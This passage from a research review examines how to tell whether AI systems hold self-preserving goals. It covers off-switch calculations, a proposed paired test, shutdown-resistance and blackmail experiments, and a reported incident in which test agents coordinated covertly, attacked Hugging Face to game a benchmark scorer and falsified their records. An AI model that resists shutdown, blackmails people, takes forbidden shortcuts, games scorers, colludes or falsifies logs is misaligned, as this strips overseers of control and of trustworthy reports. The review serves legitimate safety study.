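Ties can easily arise in practice. If disabling the switch did not lower the coffee robot's utility, the robot would get 1 by disabling it and 0.7 by leaving it alone, so it would intend to stay on. If staying on were guaranteed, both options would yield 1, and a robot that chose between them at random might still disable the switch, so the observer would miss the intention. An experimenter can avoid this by giving the robot slightly less utility when it disables the switch.

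The tie-breaking condition cannot hold for every pair of policies, because an agent that faces a tie still has to choose something. It makes sense only if one policy is the default, such as leaving the switch alone.

The number of options also matters, because the behavioural definition counts any change of policy and so covers all the alternatives at once. An observer of Daniel, the philanthropist, would miss his intention to support the clinics, because he would switch to the rival programme if the schools were certain. An experimenter can avoid this by offering two options at a time.

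No real system is optimal under every intervention. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition ascribes intentions to a very broad range of systems, and they consider it more appropriate for systems that more closely fit the model of a rational agent. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives some support for applying the definition to systems that adapt well. It proves that an investigator who knows an agent's utility function, and its optimal policy under a wide enough range of changes to the environment, can almost always reconstruct the causal structure of everything that affects the agent's utility. The investigator does this by mixing different changes in varying proportions and noting where the agent's best decision switches. If the agent is only nearly optimal, the reconstruction is approximate, and for small shortfalls in utility the error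 grows in proportion to the shortfall.

However, the theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as how to classify an image. The coffee robot's decision does affect the environment, because the robot breaks a switch. The theorem therefore does not establish that an agent has learned what its own actions cause, as intention requires. It also assumes that the investigator knows the utility function, whereas the behavioural definition is meant to work without that knowledge.

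### A game agent and a language model

Ward and colleagues apply their definition to two kinds of AI system, in early demonstrations rather than controlled experiments. The first is an agent that plays CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. The coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level. In earlier experiments by Langosco, Shah and their colleagues, an agent trained on such levels learned to run to the end and ignored coins placed elsewhere. It carried on to the end even when a coin directly in front of it made getting the coin virtually certain, so by the behavioural test it did not intend to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when a coin was in front of it, so by the same test it did.

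Ward and colleagues conclude from the negative result only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself, because testing every minimal set of outcomes is infeasible. The test could have missed a joint reason, like the tax deduction that was one of Alice's three reasons for giving to charity.

The other system is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. Ward and colleagues guarantee an outcome by adding words to the user's message, and they count any reply with a different meaning as a change of policy. In one conversation, a user who may be having a heart attack asks whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 tells the user to call the emergency services and not to self-treat. If the user adds that an ambulance is on its way, GPT-4 recommends the aspirin unless the user is allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intends the user to seek medical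 help. But medical texts give different advice before and after somebody calls for help, so a system that merely imitated such texts could change its reply in the same way.

In the "banana" conversations, GPT-4's instructions are to make the user say "banana" once. When the user asks what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hints at a long yellow fruit. If the user has already suggested a banana, it simply agrees, but if the user suggests an apple, it keeps hinting. The hints therefore depend on whether the user has said the target word, not just on whether the user has named a fruit.

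In another version, Ward and colleagues also tell GPT-4 that the user will say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and ask it to write out its reasoning. In that reasoning, GPT-4 describes "monkey" as the first step and moves on to "banana" once the user has said "monkey". Ward and colleagues present this as an instrumental goal that GPT-4 stops pursuing once achieved. But GPT-4's messages to the user change much less than its written reasoning. Both before and after the user says "monkey", GPT-4 asks the user to guess a fruit that monkeys like. The evidence for a subgoal therefore comes mainly from GPT-4's account of its own reasoning, which a purely behavioural test should not need. The instructions also included the link between the two words, so GPT-4 did not have to discover the subgoal itself.

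### When the guarantee changes something else

In Ward and colleagues' last example, a user asks GPT-4 to translate a French text containing dangerous instructions, and it does so. If the user adds that they already know how to make the product, GPT-4 refuses. Applied mechanically, the behavioural definition implies that GPT-4 translated the text to teach the user how to make the product.

Ward and colleagues offer two readings. The added sentence, in which the user named the product, may have changed GPT-4's beliefs. If GPT-4 had not recognised the subject of the text until then, just as the nephew did not recognise his uncle in the pedestrian, it did not intend to pass on the knowledge when it translated the text. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text from the start, and the added sentence may have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In that case, it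 may have intended to pass on the knowledge.

An investigator could separate the effect of the guarantee from the effect of its wording by running another conversation in which the user names the product but says that they do *not* know how to make it. If GPT-4 still refused, naming the product would be enough to explain the refusal, and the original change would be poor evidence of an intention. The investigator could also ask GPT-4 in a separate conversation what the French text was about, to find out whether the name had affected the model's beliefs or its priorities.

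### A paired test for self-preservation

The behavioural test can show that a system acts in order to stay on, but not whether it values staying on for its own sake. A pair of guarantees can help to separate the two. The test and the calculations that follow are new. Once an experimenter has found that a system resists shutdown, the test has two steps:

1. Guarantee that the system stays on, and see whether it stops resisting.
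2. Withdraw that guarantee, guarantee the system's final goal instead, and see whether it still resists.

Suppose one robot values only coffee, with a utility of 1, while another also values being on, with a utility of 0.5. As before, a person presses the switch with probability 0.3, and disabling the switch lowers the robot's utility by 0.1.

| Guarantee | Robot that wants only coffee | Robot that also values being on |
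|---|---|---|
| None | disable 0.9, leave 0.7 | disable 1.4, leave 1.05 |
| The robot stays on | disable 0.9, leave 1.0 | disable 1.4, leave 1.5 |
| The coffee arrives | disable 0.9, leave 1.0 | disable 1.4, leave 1.35 |

When both robots are certain to stay on, they stop resisting shutdown, so both intend to stay on. When the coffee is certain instead, the robot that wants only coffee leaves its off switch alone, but the other robot still disables its own.

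More generally, suppose the robot values being on at *v*. With the coffee guaranteed, disabling the switch is worth 1 + *v* − 0.1, and leaving it alone is worth 1 + 0.7*v*. The robot therefore keeps resisting if 0.3*v* > 0.1, or *v* > 1/3. A robot that valued being on at 0.2 would stop resisting, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that it wanted only coffee.

If disabling the switch lowers utility by *k* and the probability of a press is *q*, the threshold is *k*/*q*. Reducing *k* from 0.1 to 0.01 would lower the threshold from 1/3 to 1/30. But *k* should not be zero, because the robot that wanted only coffee would then be indifferent to disabling the switch once the coffee was certain, and might do it.

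| When staying on is certain | When the goal is certain | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| stops resisting | stops resisting | staying on is mainly a means to the goal |
| stops resisting | keeps resisting | the system values staying on, or has another goal that requires it |
| keeps resisting | stops resisting | disabling the switch serves the goal in some other way |
| keeps resisting | keeps resisting | habit, an unrelated reason, or disbelief in the guarantees |

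For example, a robot that needed the switch's wire to repair the coffee machine would take the wire even if the robot were certain to stay on, but would leave it if the coffee were certain to arrive anyway.

If a robot still resists being switched off when the coffee is certain, that does not prove it values survival for its own sake. It might also have a parcel to deliver. If the delivery is worth 0.5, the calculations are the same as for the robot that values being on at 0.5. To tell the two apart, the experimenter would have to guarantee the parcel as well.

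Distrust can produce the same result. Suppose a robot that wants only coffee thinks the promised coffee will arrive with probability *c* if someone switches it off. Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.7 + 0.3*c*, which is at least the 0.9 it gets by resisting only if *c* is at least 2/3. If *c* is lower, the robot would keep resisting, as if it valued being on.

Open-ended goals are harder to guarantee. A robot that wants to serve as many cups as possible would still have a reason to stay on after someone guaranteed that a thousand cups would be served, because it could always serve more. With language models, the guarantees would usually be sentences in a prompt, which could change the model's beliefs or priorities, as in the translation case.

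### Whether the system or its training adapts

Kenton and colleagues address the prior question of how to tell whether a system contains an agent at all. Their answer, which Ward and colleagues' policy oracle builds on, is that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. In their example, a mouse on an icy square can go left or right, but it slips to the opposite side a quarter of the time. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left gets it with probability 0.3. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse had time to learn this, it would go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

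Their method separates means from ends by cutting causal links. The mouse adapts to the ice because its position determines whether it gets the cheese. If its position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, it would no longer adapt to the ice. Guaranteeing the coffee in the paired test similarly removes the link between being on and getting coffee.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room. The thermostat and its designers together count as an agent, since the designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this. Kenton and colleagues likewise treat the whole training process in reinforcement learning as the agent, because a trained policy is generally fixed.

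On this view, the CoinRun agent that stopped for a coin may have been following one fixed policy that responds to what is on the screen. The adaptation happened during training, when levels with coins in different places produced a different policy. To test such a system for self-preservation, an experimenter might have to retrain it under each of the two guarantees. Language models are a less clear case because, as Ward and colleagues point out, they can adapt to new information in a prompt without further training.

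### Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a goal, instead of looking for particular intentions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two recent measures. Everitt and others (2025) take the agent's capabilities into account, and showed that goal-directedness in language models is distinct from performance. MacDermott and others (2024) base their measure on how well a proposed utility function predicts the agent's behaviour. An older measure by Orseau and others depends on how much an objective helps to compress a description of the behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that a single yes-or-no choice is already too short to compress, and that this measure could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent.

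As *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out, such measures are relative to the utility functions under consideration. This limits what they can show about self-preservation. A robot that valued being on at 1 and did not care about coffee would get 0.9 from disabling its switch and 0.7 from leaving it alone, the same as the coffee robot. The two utility functions predict the same behaviour in the off-switch model, so a score based on prediction would be the same for both. An observer could tell them apart only in a situation that separates being on from getting coffee, such as the second step of the paired test.

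Even well-designed experiments can identify a goal only under strong assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation* lists full observability, optimal behaviour, perfect generalisation to new environments and an observer who can design those environments. According to the paper, these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents based on language models, so it also looks for representations of the goal inside the model.

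### Intentions outside the causal model

Compagno and Zennaro (2026), in *Teleological Inference in Structural Causal Models via Intentional Interventions*, object to treating intentions as causal variables because such a variable would have to depend on the effects of the action it produces, creating a causal loop. It would also blur the difference between a system left to itself and one in which an agent intervenes. They extend this criticism to models with decision and utility variables, including Ward and colleagues' model. But the loop objection does not apply to that model, because a SCIM has no arrows from effects back to decisions, and Ward and colleagues define intention by comparing policies, not by adding a variable.

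Compagno and Zennaro use two linked copies of a causal model to represent what they call an *intentional intervention*. Nobody intervenes in the first copy, and in the second the agent sets a variable according to what happens in the first. For example, someone turns on a heater because the room would otherwise be cold.

The approach can help to detect agents. In one model of a house, the weather and the heater both affect the room's temperature but not each other. In 10,000 simulated observations without an agent, the weather and the heater were statistically independent. When a simulated agent turned on the heater when the room was cold, the two became dependent. An investigator who trusts the causal graph can take this dependence as a sign of an agent, but it could also mean that the graph is missing an arrow. Independence does not rule out an agent, because an agent that acted at random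 would not create the dependence.

Compagno and Zennaro infer what an agent intends by changing the effects of its action one at a time. If people smoke for pleasure, changing how much pleasure smoking gives them should affect whether they smoke, but preventing the lung damage should not. In practice, this is close to Ward and colleagues' test. It does not require the agent to be rational, but it assumes that the agent knows the true causal graph, whereas the subjective definition allows for mistaken beliefs. Testing every combination of effects would also be impractical in a large model.

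The concept of an intentional intervention does not describe precautions well. The coffee robot cannot tell whether somebody is about to press its switch, so it disables the switch either way. Because this action does not depend on what would have happened without it, it looks like an arbitrary intervention with no goal, even though the robot is protecting itself against a press.

Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to recognise intentional action without assuming any goal. They object that in Kenton and colleagues' approach the goals an observer finds depend on which variables the observer chooses. Their own proposal uses five measures from information theory, the mathematical study of uncertainty and prediction:

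- *Conflict* is high if the action is hard to predict from events in the environment.
- *Control* is high if the agent acts despite events that made the action less likely.
- *Memory* is high if past actions help to predict the next one.
- *Endogeny* is high if no single event predicts the action.
- *Complexity* is high if events predict the action better together than separately.

An action counts as more or less intentional depending on its scores on all five measures. Pandžić and colleagues expect agents that plan with a model of their environment to score higher on memory, endogeny and complexity than agents that act by reflex, but they have not yet tested this. The coffee robot would score zero for both conflict and memory because it disables its switch every time, which makes its action perfectly predictable, even though its reason for acting is clear. Because the measures do not identify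 the content of a goal, even a high score could not show whether a robot was protecting itself or its ability to fetch coffee.

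## Evidence on self-preserving subgoals in AI systems

Researchers have tested language models in scenarios where the model is about to be shut down or replaced, and some models resisted. This resistance has at least four possible explanations. The model may be pursuing a task that it cannot finish once it is off. It may have staying on as a goal in itself. Its instructions may conflict without making clear which takes priority. Or it may be playing a role, because the prompt resembles the start of a story about a rogue computer.

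Each explanation predicts that a different change would end the resistance, so comparing experimental conditions is more informative than measuring how often a system misbehaves.

| Explanation | What should end the resistance |
|---|---|
| Staying on is a means to the task | Completing the task, or making its completion certain |
| The model values staying on for its own sake | A guarantee that it will stay on, but not a completed task |
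| The instructions conflict | A clear statement of which instruction comes first |
| The model is playing a role | A realistic setting without the cues that suggest the role |

The explanations overlap because a language model usually gets its task from its instructions. Telling it that shutdown comes first resolves a conflict and also changes what it is trying to achieve.

### Office tasks with a forbidden shortcut

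*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) looked for self-preserving and resource-seeking behaviour without using dramatic scenarios. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on seven tasks at a computer terminal. In one, the model had to finish some analyses before the machine it was using went out of service. In another, it had to keep a cloud service running on too small a budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's credits.

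Every model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1 per cent. The table gives the number for each condition, and some of these numbers are calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| As baseline, but somebody is watching | 6 |
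| As baseline, but the policy is vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical and the stakes are existential | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless for the task | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The most useful comparison is between the two conditions that permit the shortcut, because they differ only in whether the shortcut helps with the task. The models almost stopped taking the shortcut when it no longer helped, so they had mostly taken it to do the task. The transcripts support this conclusion. A review confirmed that the shortcut served the task in 83 of the 86 cases, and in 74 of those 83 the model had tried the official route first.

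Confusion over the rules explains some of the cases, since the number rose from 4 to 14 when the policy was vague. Role-play is a less likely explanation here than in other experiments, because the setting was mundane and only 11 transcripts clearly mentioned the possibility of a test, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. The experiment gives the least evidence on whether models value staying on for its own sake, because no condition guaranteed that the task would be completed while leaving the threat of shutdown in place. Existential stakes made no difference, but they were conveyed in only a few words of the prompt, which is a mild threat.

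Models also differed greatly. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 had none in 168 runs each. (Assuming independent runs, no cases in 168 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8 per cent.) When approved savings left one budget 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. The shortcut would have helped both models equally, so the example shows that an agent may not pursue a subgoal even when it would be useful.

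The rate also depends on small changes to the environment. In a follow-up on the three tasks with the most shortcuts, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem reduced this to 4 of 18. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also cite a March 2026 study by Hopman and others, which found low rates of scheming in realistic scenarios and a strong response to prompts that encouraged the model to act independently.

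### Shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known shutdown experiments come from Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation that first reported them in 2025. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a later version with thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of maths problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, it learned that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further questions after that request. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

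Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72 per cent of runs. When Palisade added that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task, Grok 4 resisted in 67 per cent of runs. Its resistance fell to 2 per cent only when Palisade told it to put shutdown above every other instruction.

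In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda used a similar set-up to investigate the cause. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five situations and counted the model as complying only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
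| Advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Gemini's 93 per cent non-compliance rate in the first row counts attempts to save its answers or hand them in early, as well as resistance to shutdown. In the last three situations, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all of their 500 runs. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below about 0.3 per cent.

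Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the behaviour better than a survival drive. The final row is the best evidence against such a drive, because it keeps the instructions the same and changes only what the model would lose by being shut down. This is much like the second step of the paired test for self-preservation, which guarantees that the final goal will be achieved and checks whether the system still resists. A model with a strong preference for staying on would have had a reason to resist after finishing its maths, but none did. A weak preference could still exist and go undetected if the model's preference for following instructions was stronger.

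The row about wiping the model is hard to interpret, because a clear order to comply might outweigh a real wish to survive, and the model might not believe the threat. In a third of the non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, and 89 per cent of those with one, Gemini's written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. Some of the apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve what the model took to be a trick question.

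One objection to the confusion explanation is that the advance instruction was not very ambiguous. A pupil told to let anyone who asks take his pen during a quiz would be unlikely to hide it. Palisade's own clarified prompts also failed to remove all resistance, though Google DeepMind found that they worked less well than its own prompts. Confusion is an especially poor explanation for Grok 4, which kept resisting after an instruction that covered the conflict with its task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test Grok 4. But a model that put great value on its survival would probably not give it up because of stronger wording, so the fall to 2 per cent also counts against self-preservation as an explanation.

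Palisade's researchers have said that the behaviour comes largely from a drive to complete tasks, and that they never attributed it to a general survival motive. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what such a drive shows. In the discussion below the DeepMind post, one reader argues that the models do infer that avoiding shutdown would serve their goal, but give more weight to explicit instructions. The reader adds that instructions can block only the bad subgoals that a developer thinks of. One of the investigators replies that "narrow" instrumental convergence means that a model avoids shutdown because shutdown would stop its current task, while "general" convergence means that training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever it is doing. He thinks the experiment supports only the narrow claim. The reader answers that the theory of convergence requires only narrow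 reasoning repeated across many tasks.

In theory, a convergent subgoal need not be a lasting trait. But the maths test varies the instructions and not the goal, so it cannot show that the reasoning behind the subgoal recurs across tasks. An experimenter could test this by giving the same model many unrelated tasks and checking whether it resists shutdown in every case where shutdown would prevent success, and in no others.

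Thorstad adds that whether a model resisted shutdown in Palisade's test made no difference to anyone's safety, and that most of the resistance that continued despite clear instructions came from one of the thirteen models. He accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that these results are much evidence of whether they would resist when their actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

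### What models write about shutdown

The benchmark *InstrumentalEval* (He et al., 2025) tests models' written answers rather than their actions. It has 76 scenarios in six groups, including shutdown evasion, self-replication and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second language model classifies each answer by whether it shows instrumental convergence.

A later implementation of the benchmark used GPT-4o both to answer and to grade. GPT-4o labelled 54 per cent of the answers as convergent, including 95 per cent of those about shutdown and none of those about deception. The original code gave similar results for most groups, but for "strategically appearing aligned" it gave 64 per cent, compared with 36 per cent in the later implementation. That group has only eleven scenarios, so the difference is three answers.

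These scores cannot distinguish between any of the four explanations. A model loses nothing by writing a plan for avoiding shutdown, and such a plan may be what the prompt seems to require. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) showed how much the prompt matters by adding one of two short endings to each scenario and testing several versions of Qwen3, an open model. One ending told the model to prioritise uninterrupted completion of its objective, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. For the 30-billion-parameter version trained to follow instructions, the convergence rate was 82 per cent with the first ending and 3 per cent with the second. For the version without that training, the rates were 60 and 25 per cent.

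The models that were better at following instructions changed more, which suggests the benchmark largely measures responsiveness to prompts. Hoscilowicz avoids inferring intentions from the labels, because several incompatible accounts of what happens inside the model would fit the same answers.

The benchmark is more useful for comparing versions of one model on the same scenarios. It was built to test whether reinforcement learning makes models more likely to pursue instrumental goals, as one might expect if training for success teaches a model to value whatever leads to it. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this at sixteen stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open reasoning model.

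| Stage of training | Answers labelled convergent |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths and coding problems. Convergent answers became more common at first and then much rarer. In a larger model from the same family, the rate was 36 per cent at the start and 22 per cent at the end. This is evidence against a simple rule that more reinforcement learning produces more self-preserving answers, at least for training on short problems where resources and survival make no difference.

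The exact figures are less certain. A second grader agreed with the first on 88 per cent of the final model's answers but only 55 per cent at the peak, so the choice of grader matters most there. Alparslan and colleagues also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words. If later versions reasoned at greater length, some may have reached the limit before proposing anything, which would lower their scores for a reason unrelated to their goals.

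### A threat of replacement

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025) placed sixteen models in fictional companies. In the scenario that attracted the most attention, a model can infer from emails that a supervisor is having an affair and plans to shut the model down at five o'clock. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. In others, the model faced only a threat of replacement, and some models still resorted to blackmail. Explicit warnings against harmful behaviour did not stop the blackmail. The versions without a conflict seem at first to isolate a wish to survive, because the model has no contradictory goals to reconcile and its replacement would not work against it.

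However, a model can have a reason to avoid replacement even when everybody shares its goal. Suppose the coffee robot is to be replaced by a new robot that will deliver the coffee with probability *s*. Successful resistance lowers its utility from 1 to 0.9, while accepting replacement is worth *s*. A robot that wants only to deliver coffee will therefore resist unless it thinks the new robot is at least 90 per cent reliable. The threat-only condition can reveal a final goal of survival only if the model is confident that its successor will do the job about as well. Some models' reasoning fits this account. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), they sometimes argued from their value to the organisation rather than from their own interest.

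The same review points out that the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so a model may have treated blackmail as the solution to a problem it had been set. The review rates the evidence for self-preservation as "consistent weak positive" and concludes that nobody can yet distinguish an instrumental goal from a simpler reaction to the scenario. Its other source of evidence is a 2024 study by Greenblatt and others, in which models reasoned explicitly about preserving their preferences during training. This behavior is closer to Bostrom's subgoal of keeping one's final goals than to avoiding shutdown. Neither study tested slower strategies, such as gathering resources in advance or hiding abilities.

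*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to treat their continued operation as worth preserving. An automated auditor talked to them in 36 scenarios, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. One conversation that scored 8 contained clear arguments for keeping the model running, but no refusal or deception.

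The trained models argued against shutdown by listing what would be lost, such as unfinished work and accumulated knowledge of the user. These are instrumental reasons, even though the training aimed to make the models value their survival for its own sake. A model's stated reasons are therefore weak evidence about whether it values survival as a means or as an end. Researchers could use models trained this way to check the paired test, since they should keep resisting shutdown even when their task is certain to succeed. If the test could not detect self-preservation in them, finding none in an ordinary model would mean little.

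### The comparison with talking apes

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Early reports were exciting. A chimpanzee called Washoe, for example, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every sign his own chimpanzee, Nim, made, and found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right ones.

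Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, criticise research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own. They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, many studies lack hypotheses and control conditions, the theory is unclear, and researchers describe the results in language that assumes the systems have beliefs and desires. They do not claim that such behaviour is impossible or unlikely in future systems.

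One criticism of the shutdown experiments is that their results are ordinary and seem alarming only because they involve shutdown. A model given two contradictory instructions sometimes follows one and sometimes the other. If a model were told to recommend one dessert and also told that another was better, it might waver in the same way, and nobody would be alarmed. The maths test would be better with a control in which the model is told to abandon the problems and start a different job instead of being shut down. If it ignored that instruction just as often, its behaviour would have little to do with being switched off.

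Critics also object that the blackmail study's scenario closed off other ways to reach the goal and put strong pressure on the model. A researcher involved in the study replied that it was always presented as a stress test, not as a picture of normal use. He agrees that controls are essential for measuring how likely a model is to misbehave. They matter less when the aim is to find out whether a model ever fails, because a single example refutes the claim that it never does. This is a fair defence, but it also means that the blackmail rates are weak evidence of how often models would choose self-preservation when they had other options.

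The two sides disagree more sharply about role-play. Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without being inclined to violence. The other side replies that if a model plays characters with beliefs and desires, it makes sense to ask what those characters want, especially the helpful assistant that most users meet. A model with access to real tools can also do real damage while playing a part. If the behaviour is role-play, resistance should appear when a prompt calls up a character that would resist, and should be rare when the usual assistant does ordinary work. The low rates in the office tasks fit that prediction.

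### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had been doing and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

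The investigators inferred that the agents' main aim was to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, not to steal solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the benchmark, and they were trying to learn enough about the scorer from data held by Hugging Face to get a passing score anyway.

The inference rests on more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged, and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and written reasoning. The agents' behaviour also supports it. Before the attack, they already had an illegitimate way to produce the answers their tasks required, and many were confident that no legitimate solution existed, so they had little need to attack anyone to obtain answers. This reasoning is close to the behavioural test of intention, in which an outcome that is already secure cannot explain further effort to bring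 it about.

The agents thought they lacked a way to make the answers acceptable. They believed that the scorer would check how an agent had found its answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented such a check. Their reason for the attack was therefore a mistaken belief, and an investigator who looked only at how the scorer worked would not have found it.

Conflicting instructions do not explain the agents' decision to join. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the shared effort to cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part. At least one agent refused after describing the activity as malicious. Role-play is harder to rule out, since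 a hacking exercise casts the model as a hacker, but the agents knew they had left the exercise, which counts against role-play as a full explanation.

The agents do not appear to have been aiming for self-preservation. Agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their chances on their own tasks, and some crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the others. Their recruiters often chose agents with little budget left, so the volunteers may have had little to lose. Still, an agent that valued only its own survival or score would have had no reason to volunteer. The volunteers' behaviour fits a subgoal that served many agents, because a general way to satisfy the scorer would have helped with every task.

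The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. In the cases that the investigators saw, the stated purpose was always to deceive the automated scorer, not people. If that was the real purpose, misleading anyone who later read the records was only a side effect. One investigator's personal account, published in Planned Obsolescence, was reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter suggested that the system may simply have been trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do so. Those would be instrumental goals, and this simple explanation would not make the behavior less worrying.

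The evidence has limits. The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI systems that often made mistakes. The data was missing a small part of the agents' activity, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained some falsified entries, though all the ones the investigators found were small. The agents' interest in Hugging Face fell after they found nothing useful about the scorer, which would fit the inferred aim, but many of their runs ended at about the same time, which may also explain the drop.

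The most direct check would be to rerun the agents, tell them exactly how the scorer works and see whether they still attack. METR could not do this with the main model involved because OpenAI did not make it available for questioning.
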